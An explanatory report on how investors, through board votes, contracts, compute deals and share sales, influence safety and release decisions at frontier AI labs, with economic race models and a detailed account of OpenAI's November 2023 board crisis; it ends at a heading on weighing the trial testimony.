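# How investors influence the governance and safety decisions of AI labs

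## Who funds AI labs and how investors can affect their decisions

Frontier labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They spend far more on computing than their founders could supply, so they raise money from outsiders, who then have an interest, and sometimes a say, in how the company is run. Some of a lab's decisions affect public safety, such as whether to release, delay, restrict or stop a model, and what tests, staff and money to devote to preventing harm from it. People disagree about how much investors shape these decisions. Some think investors push labs to launch models too early. Others think investors have good reason to fear a disaster, or have too little control to make a difference.

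Much of the worry about investor influence concerns how long labs test a model before launching it. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a lab gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market, while more time for testing gives its researchers more confidence that a launch is safe. Israel said the two are "at least theoretically in tension". The value of an investor's shares reflects the gains from an early launch, but it reflects harm to the public only in part, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

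### Why labs need outside capital

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips running for months, and serving it to customers takes more. Labs have to reserve that capacity years ahead. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments when it amended its listing documents in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that pace. They make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep paying.

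The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. The company depends on investors mostly for future funding, which makes it hard to judge how much any one investor's money matters at a given time.

### The kinds of investor

Venture capital funds usually invest early. A venture fund pools other people's money, typically for about ten years. It must then turn its shares back into cash through a stock market listing, a sale of the company or a tender offer, which is an organised purchase of existing shares. It expects most of its companies to disappoint and a few to earn enough to make up for the rest. If a company fails, the fund loses only what it invested. Allocations, a fund-services company, names Lightspeed and Sequoia as two venture backers of Anthropic.

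A strategic investor is a company that invests partly for commercial reasons, often as the lab's cloud or chip supplier. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% when Anthropic listed in November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Both companies rent computing capacity to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models. Anthropic writes that they and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The return on its shares may matter less to a strategic investor than what the lab pays it for computing. According to accounts analysed by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders.

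State funds, which invest a government's money, can wait decades for a return, and the government may also want data centres on its territory or early access to the technology. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic. The blogger jeanne-s (2026), who surveyed the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged the risk of authoritarian states gaining influence over AI.

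Once a company lists its shares, anyone can buy them, though large asset managers and pension funds end up with much of the stock. They want returns, and many also want votes in proportion to what they own. In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) argued that shares with extra votes should lose them within seven years of a listing unless each class of holders votes to keep them. Votes matter particularly to index funds, which must hold whatever is in the index and so cannot sell a company's shares over its safety policy.

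Founders and employees are investors too. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. At the listing price of $83, each stake is worth roughly $20 billion, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. According to jeanne-s's figures, employees held about a quarter of OpenAI in March 2026. Staff who own shares gain from a high valuation, as other shareholders do, but unlike outside shareholders they can also threaten to resign.

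### From a shareholding to a safety decision

Formal control is power written into law, a charter or a contract, such as votes, board seats, consent rights and the right to sue. Informal leverage is power that comes from what a lab needs, such as its next funding round, computing capacity, customers or staff. Investors can have informal leverage without formal control. OpenAI's investors had no vote over the board that fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff.

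Electing directors is the best-known formal way for investors to influence a lab, but it affects model releases only indirectly. Shareholders choose directors, directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive or a deputy usually decides whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that at OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone Altman designates makes the decision. A safety committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI can overrule that decision and halt a release. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who decides. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit mandate in it that such decisions go to the board. An investor who can replace directors can therefore change who runs a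 lab, slowly and with some difficulty, but cannot directly order a launch.

Venture investors commonly negotiate consent rights, which let them veto steps such as issuing new shares, selling the company or rewriting its charter. These rights can affect AI models even if the terms don't mention them. For example, if a lab wants to sell new shares to fund a long delay to a model, an investor who dislikes the delay and must approve the sale can ask for something in return.

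Funding can come with conditions. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, it had to publish many of its investor contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Such a clause can discourage caution even if nobody at Google expresses an opinion about safety, because Anthropic may lose some of the money if holding back a model makes it miss a target. An investor can also decline to join the next round, which other investors may take as a bad sign. How much this hurts depends on how many others are waiting to invest, and a company with $131 billion in the bank can withstand a good deal of this pressure.

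Computing capacity is harder to replace than money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". The same suppliers' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, by Lichtenberg's account. A supplier in that position could put heavy pressure on a lab, but the lab is also a major customer. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", which averages about $2.3 billion a month over the contracts. A lab with such commitments can still delay a model and use the chips for something else, such as testing, but it must keep paying for them without the new model's revenue, so the delay costs more than it would if the lab could return the capacity.

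The last way investors can influence a lab is by selling their shares. Shares in a listed company can be sold in seconds, but selling shares in a private company is difficult because there may be no buyer or the company may have to approve one. Heavy selling of a listed company's shares lowers their price, which makes it more expensive to raise new capital and reduces the pay of employees who hold stock. Executives notice these effects whether or not the investors sold over safety concerns.

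### What directors owe investors

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty in the interests of the corporation and its shareholders. Shareholders can sue, but in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, they seldom win over an ordinary business decision. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. If a judge accepts this, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise. The duty is therefore less strict than people often think when they say, roughly as jeanne-s does, that shareholders can sue a board for failing to maximise profit. A board that holds back a model because an accident could ruin the company is well protected. Its decision would be harder to defend if it had a conflict of interest or admitted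 that the delay would never benefit shareholders.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with duties beyond those to shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files to sell shares to the public, the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

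This changes the reasons a board may give for its decisions. It can defend a costly delay by arguing that it makes the public safer, without having to show that shareholders will eventually profit, but it is not required to delay anything. Israel called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate". OpenAI is a partial exception, because state attorneys general made it agree that its directors would put the mission first in safety and security decisions.

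Members of the public, including customers, employees and campaign groups, have no right to sue over the balance itself either. Only shareholders do, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. jeanne-s objects that this leaves enforcement to the people with the strongest financial reasons not to bother. That objection was fair for Anthropic while it was private. At its listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake would cost $30 billion. Since the listing, about 24,000 shares at the offer price are enough, and a foundation or a wealthy critic could buy them. To win, the claimant would have to show something close to a complete disregard for one of the three interests, or a trade-off that no reasonable person would make. jeanne-s cites no reported case in which a shareholder has succeeded.

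By contrast, SpaceX, the Elon Musk rocket company that bought the AI lab xAI in February 2026, is an ordinary corporation under Texas law. According to SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), a shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must hold, alone or with others, 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. The shareholder must then prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

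### Five labs compared

| Lab | Who elects the board | Who holds most votes | Largest outside holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | The foundation, on board seats; no one owns most of the equity | Microsoft, 27% (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | A trust whose members have no financial stake elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three | The co-founders, 50.1% on general matters | Amazon, 14.6%, without votes |
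| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet, controls it; Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about half of Alphabet's votes | Large index-fund managers |
| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | BlackRock, 6.6% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Holders of ten-vote shares elect 51% of directors; all voting shareholders elect the rest | Elon Musk, about 82% | Valor Equity Partners, 6.7% of the one-vote shares |

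Outside investors cannot elect a majority of the board at any of the five companies against the wishes of the founders, the trust or the foundation. Dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes, prevent this at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, objects that these shares give Zuckerberg voting power at Meta far beyond his economic stake, which the data site Simply Wall St puts at 13.5%.

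Investors can have influence at these companies even with few or no votes. Valor holds a small share of the votes at SpaceX, but its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on the board, and Valor leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20 billion in total. Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, so any influence it has must come through its contracts, its chips and its cloud customers.

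### Why the evidence is thin

Private companies publish little, and listed ones may withhold much. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it filed, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's. Securities rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and not material to investors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to disclose so little.

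Even complete contracts between investors and labs would not record their informal conversations. An investor may phone a chief executive and leave no record of what either of them wanted. A chief executive may also decide not to propose a delay because they already know what the investor would say. This second kind of influence leaves no documents and causes no open disagreement, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a decision the lab would have made anyway.

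Researchers therefore have to work from partial evidence. Charters and contracts show what investors are allowed to do, but not whether they did it. Sworn testimony is closer to actual decisions, but witnesses have an interest in protecting their reputations and winning their lawsuits, and courts hear only about relationships that broke down. Share prices show how traders reacted to a launch or an accident, but not whether executives changed course as a result. Voting records are exact and public, but at a company with a controlling founder they mostly show other shareholders being outvoted. Studies of older industries offer the best chance of separating cause from coincidence, because they can compare many firms over many years. Such comparisons are harder for frontier labs, because there are only a handful of them and most have had outside investors for less than a decade.

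## Economic theory: when investors gain from caution and when from speed

An investor can judge whether a lab should delay a model by comparing what an accident would cost them with what the delay would. Two investors in the same lab may reach opposite conclusions if one owns little else and the other owns shares in companies across the economy. Economic theory can show which investors ought to prefer caution, but not whether they realize it or whether the lab listens to them.

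### Why investors might restrain a lab

Lawsuits, lost customers and government bans pass part of the cost of an accident on to shareholders. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formalizes this argument. In its model, a provider sells access to an AI model to firms that build products on it. Accidents cost those firms money, so they either train the model further themselves or pay the provider for extra safety training. The provider faces no legal liability or reputational damage, but it invests in safety because its customers will pay for it.

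This works only when the harm reaches a paying customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, which harm the person depicted. It argues that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that labs particularly neglect catastrophic risks, and proposes making them buy insurance. Insurers would then require minimum precautions. The risk of a remote disaster would also appear in the lab's accounts as a yearly premium, which investors would find harder to ignore.

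A universal owner, such as a large pension fund with holdings across the economy, has a broader financial reason for caution. If a lab's model helped someone shut down banks or power grids, the fund would lose money on hundreds of other companies. Hart and Zingales (2017) note in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that diversified shareholders care about the total value of the market, and that managers who serve them may avoid some of the harm one firm does to another. The same managers may also compete less and raise prices.

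Outside investors might also restrain a founder who underestimates the danger. Economists have long argued that large shareholders are useful because they have enough at stake to watch managers closely. Hart and Zingales warn that protecting a board from shareholders makes it hard to remove incompetent managers. But outside investors in the frontier labs lack the votes to replace a board, and it's unclear whether founders are less cautious than investors. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Investors who removed a founder with those views might get a successor who develops AI faster.

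### Why investors might push a lab to go faster

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues, by contrast, that the people who financed the industry have bet on speed and will not let labs slow down. It cites Anthropic's computing agreements, worth up to $517 billion over eleven months by one estimate. The size of these commitments shows that a delay would be expensive, but not that any investor has blocked one, and the paper gives no example. There are stronger theoretical reasons to expect investors to resist a delay.

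Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a lab worth $50 billion causes an accident that does $500 billion of damage, the shareholders lose $50 billion, and the remaining $450 billion falls on the victims, their insurers or the state. If the damage were ten times greater, the shareholders would still lose $50 billion.

Venture capital adds another incentive to take risks. The managers of a venture fund commonly keep about a fifth of its profits but don't repay its losses. If they put $100 million into a bet with equal odds of doubling the money or losing it all, the bet breaks even on average. But the managers make $20 million if it succeeds and lose nothing if it fails, so on average they gain $10 million and their clients lose $10 million. Managers who lose too often will struggle to raise another fund, which limits this incentive.

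Short horizons may matter too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that quarterly pressure on listed companies leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. But short horizons encourage recklessness mainly when future buyers of the shares can't see the danger. If buyers can see it, they will pay less, so even an investor who plans to sell in two years should worry about an accident in year five. Buyers may realistically miss the danger because, as *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) acknowledges, managers usually know far more than investors about the costs and benefits of a precaution. Managers may also have their own reasons to withhold what they know.

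Even an investor who understands the danger may oppose a delay if rivals would take the business. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Falling behind led people to make unsafe choices. The data did not support the prediction that behaviour would differ between levels of risk, or show that people's own appetite for risk played a role. The experiment was very different from corporate decision-making, but it gives a reason to doubt that replacing a bold chief executive with a careful one would be enough to prevent unsafe development, since the careful one might also make unsafe choices after falling behind.

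Competition can favour waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that an advantage to moving first can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. An investor could welcome that delay, since the rival would bear the consequences of any early mistakes.

### A worked example

A simple formula combines several of these arguments. Let L be the value of an investor's stake in a lab, D the value of everything else the investor owns, and h the share of D that an accident would destroy. Assume that an accident would also wipe out L. A delay lowers the probability of an accident by Δp and costs a share c of the stake. The delay is worth it to the investor when:

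Δp(L + hD) > cL

The left side is the expected loss that the delay prevents, and the right side is what the delay costs. Suppose the stake is worth $10 billion, an accident would destroy 20% of the investor's other holdings, and a delay would lower the probability of an accident by one percentage point but cost 5% of the stake.

| Investor's situation | Expected loss prevented | Cost of delay | Better for the investor |
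| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owns nothing but the stake | 1% × $10bn = $0.1bn | $0.5bn | Speed |
| Owns another $400bn | 1% × ($10bn + $80bn) = $0.9bn | $0.5bn | Delay |
| Owns another $400bn, but rivals undo half the risk reduction | $0.45bn | $0.5bn | Speed |

With these numbers and no response from rivals, the investor prefers a delay once D passes $200 billion, or twenty times the stake. A diversified pension fund could easily pass that ratio. An Anthropic co-founder with about $20 billion of shares would need another $400 billion of assets to prefer a delay, so the financial case for caution is much weaker for the people who hold most of the votes. Even the pension fund would stop preferring a delay if rivals undid more than about 44% of the benefit.

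The example leaves out deaths, as well as losses to people who own no shares, because neither appears in a portfolio. An accident that killed a million people but barely moved share prices would hardly affect the result. The example also assumes that AI can only hurt the rest of the portfolio, whereas a universal owner probably holds chipmakers, cloud companies and rival labs. A delay might reduce the chipmakers' sales, which would increase its cost to the fund. But if customers moved to a rival lab that the fund also owned, the fund would recover some of its losses. Finally, nobody can measure Δp to within a percentage point, and an investor who guesses 0.5 instead of 1 gets the opposite answer in the second row.

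### Voting, selling and refusing to invest

Investors may also care about harm to other people for its own sake. The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should generally make as much money as possible within the rules of society, and leave charity to their shareholders. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if shareholders can undo the harm separately. In their example, shareholders who worry about mass shootings may do more good by having Walmart stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than by donating the profits to gun control. Releasing a dangerous AI model looks similar, since shareholders couldn't use their dividends to take it back. Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should pursue shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, and that shareholders should vote on such questions.

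In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to others. The clean choice gives up $50 of profit to prevent $60 of harm. A shareholder will vote for it only if they count a dollar of harm to others as worth more than about 83 cents of their own money.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales reach a more hopeful result by changing one assumption. In the 2017 paper, a shareholder with a millionth of the shares takes responsibility for a millionth of the harm. In the later paper, the shareholder still bears only a millionth of the cost but considers all the harm their vote would prevent if it decided the outcome. So if most diversified shareholders care even slightly about others, they will vote for any precaution whose benefits to society exceed its costs.

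Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic chemical, PFOA, into the Ohio River instead of burning it. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented about $350 million of harm. An investor with $500,000 spread across the US stock market would have borne about 19 cents of the cost, so almost any concern for others would have been enough for that investor to vote for burning. The Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million. It would have preferred pollution unless it valued a dollar of harm to others at more than about one cent. Broccardo and colleagues stress that they have no evidence the family was involved in the decision.

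The threshold depends heavily on the changed assumption. If the small investor took responsibility for only a proportional share of the harm, as in the 2017 paper, they would need to value a dollar of harm to others at more than 5 cents. That is still modest, but it's about a hundred million times the threshold in the later paper. Both versions also require shareholders to have a vote that counts and to know roughly what the harm and the precaution would cost. Few outside investors in frontier labs have such a vote or this information.

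Founders can have good or bad reasons for withholding votes from shareholders. Hart and Zingales describe an "amoral drift" in which a bidder who cares only about profit buys a responsible company and makes it less responsible. The bidder offers a little more than the company is worth under its current policy. Each small shareholder accepts, even if most would have voted against the sale, because one person's refusal won't stop it. Legal changes have made such takeovers difficult in the United States. Dual-class shares can prevent them, but they also protect a reckless founder from shareholders who want more caution.

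Investors without votes can sell their shares, which economists call exit, as opposed to voice. Selling works by lowering the share price until managers decide that changing would pay. But other investors buy the cheaper shares, which offsets much of the fall. Broccardo and colleagues find that if every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would sell unless the most socially concerned investors valued a dollar of harm to others at more than about 4 cents. Selling works better than voting when most investors are entirely selfish, because a minority that would lose a vote can still sell. It also attracts more publicity, because the news covers each famous investor who sells.

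*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates how much a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract investors, rises when socially conscious investors sell its shares. The estimate is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point, because these investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth and other investors readily swap one diversified set of shares for another. For a lab raising $10 billion, that would be about $440,000 a year. Berk told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that a much more generous estimate of the money involved gives 8 basis points, which would be $8 million a year. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that socially conscious investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a substantial effect.

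Berk and van Binsbergen's estimates come from listed companies, so they fit Anthropic after its listing better than a private lab seeking a few very large investors. Still, they expect that refusing to fund a profitable project will change little, because someone else will fund it. They think investors do more good by funding worthwhile projects that would lose money, or by buying shares and using the votes.

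Staff may be able to make a stronger threat than either kind of investor. Broccardo and colleagues argue that a worker boycott is more likely to succeed when the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace, as leading AI researchers are.

### What happens when labs race

The worked example uses a fixed number for how rivals respond. Researchers have tried to explain that response with models of AI races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care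 who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. If e falls to 0.5, the risk with two teams falls to zero.

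The model doesn't include investors, but they could change two of its parameters. Investors who finance an additional lab increase n, the number of labs. Investors who own shares in several labs have a lower e than the labs do, because they lose less when one lab beats another. An investor with equal stakes in every lab would have an e of zero and would want complete safety, but would still have to persuade the executives.

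Investors can also spread information. Armstrong and colleagues find that when teams know each other's capabilities, the risk in the two-team example rises from 50% to 67%. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, however, finds that the effect depends on what teams learn. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut more corners on safety. Investors who demand more disclosure could therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on how close the race is.

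*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% probability of catastrophe. This payoff excludes losses to everyone else, so an investor who owned all three labs and cared only about money would choose the slower pace, even with no other holdings to protect.

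These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a level of competition at which the labs would race. Gan's more useful result is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. The last row of the worked example shows the same problem. Investors who would oppose a delay at their own lab may therefore support a rule that delays every lab. The Harris School of Public Policy reports a similar argument by the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who thinks it helps explain why AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on development.

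*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If their technology gets too far ahead of that research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Gan notes that in a model of this kind by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, a permanent race is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high. If investors reason in the same way, their caution will depend on how likely they think a disaster is, which people in the field disagree about enormously.

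Recent models that include finance are mostly about wasted money. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue, so firms commit more capital than is good for society. That suggests investors supply too much money for speed, but the paper is about a financial bust, not unsafe AI. All these race models treat each firm as a single decision-maker, so they can't show what happens when investors and executives disagree.

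### Should people who fear AI invest in labs?

Some people invest in labs despite believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round. In an online discussion, Tallinn described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic if he had not. He also donates more as his wealth grows, and he thinks his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is when shares in a successful lab should be worth most.

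A critic in the discussion replied that early backing from people concerned about safety had helped Anthropic get started, and that it would have been better to coordinate against creating another competitor. Tallinn accepted that having "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. In the example above from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%. If the third team would have existed anyway, Tallinn's money changed who owned it but did not add to the risk. Berk and van Binsbergen's view that others will fund profitable projects supports the idea that it would have existed, although their evidence doesn't come from start-ups.

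Investors may also have non-financial concerns. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and feared that owning shares would bias his judgement. He added that people may find it harder to criticise a company publicly after investing in it, and suggested that they publish their concerns first. Tallinn answered that, outside AI, he could not remember worrying that a start-up would do more harm than good. He believes venture capitalists tend to dismiss catastrophic risks from AI mainly because their experience with other companies makes them reluctant to treat AI as an exception.

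Tallinn also conceded that the policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives before an investor can sell private shares and donate the money. He was writing before Anthropic's listing, which made selling easier. He didn't think the result would obviously have been better if he had declined to invest, though he allowed that the difference might not be visible yet.

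## Testimony and reporting: the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Tallinn was deciding whether to invest in a lab. Investors who already own part of one may strongly oppose what its board does, as OpenAI's investors did in November 2023. The four directors who fired Altman did not consult any investors, and three of them lost their seats when he returned five days later. The episode is unusually well documented because many of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

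Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders, and that Microsoft had helped. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune (2026). The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

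### The capped-profit structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond that. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their money. Later investors negotiated their own caps, which Altman described in 2021 as single-digit multiples, according to the online note *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

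OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no vote in choosing its members. Investors signed documents accepting that OpenAI's charter came before their returns, even if they lost their whole investment. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had seen OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors".

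Microsoft still had some formal control. The technology news site GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, found an OpenAI memo from June 2019 describing investors' right to approve "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payouts to investors, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. It could therefore block a merger but could not stop the board from firing the chief executive.

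The profit cap also restrained investors less than it might seem. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". She expected Microsoft to make far more from selling cloud services to OpenAI than from its capped return. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that by January 2023 Microsoft's target return was $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, about seven times its money. The target would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in just under four years. An investor that far below its cap has much the same reason to want fast growth as an ordinary shareholder.

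There is some sworn evidence that Microsoft's money affected OpenAI's priorities before the crisis. Mira Murati, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in 2022 that the goal people at the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. According to her notes, Altman had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI to reach that figure before they would justify another investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation. This is Murati's account of what Altman said Microsoft wanted, and Altman might have exaggerated the demand to motivate staff.

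Text messages from January 2023 are more direct. Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. Altman already hoped to do so by the end of that month, and the paid version came out on 1 February, so Nadella's answer may have changed nothing. Neither the revenue target nor the messages concerned a safety test. The board knew less about the product than Microsoft did. Toner and McCauley testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

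### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, four directors signed a document removing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They were McCauley; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever had written the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The directors told Altman at noon on Friday and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

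Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard that the board was firing him. Toner testified that no investor or customer had contributed to the decision, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company that day, as did head of research Jakub Pachocki and several other researchers.

Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* that Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global worked over the weekend to reinstate Altman and replace the board. Mollman added that Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing capacity and might not yet have delivered all the money it had promised. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the paperwork for a subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Scott wrote to colleagues that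 weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

The directors still refused to back down, and on Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29 billion. Even the lower figure was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

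On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

Employees also stood to lose a share sale. Thrive was leading a tender offer for their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Thrive had not yet sent the money and that the deal might be in jeopardy if Altman stayed away. According to Bloomberg's sources, Microsoft would accept Altman's return if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent a repeat. *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) reported that some venture investors considered suing the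 directors, fearing that their shares would become worthless if Altman went to Microsoft.

On Tuesday, Altman negotiated with the remaining directors while texting Microsoft's executives about who should join the board. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo kept his board seat, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

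### How far to trust the witnesses

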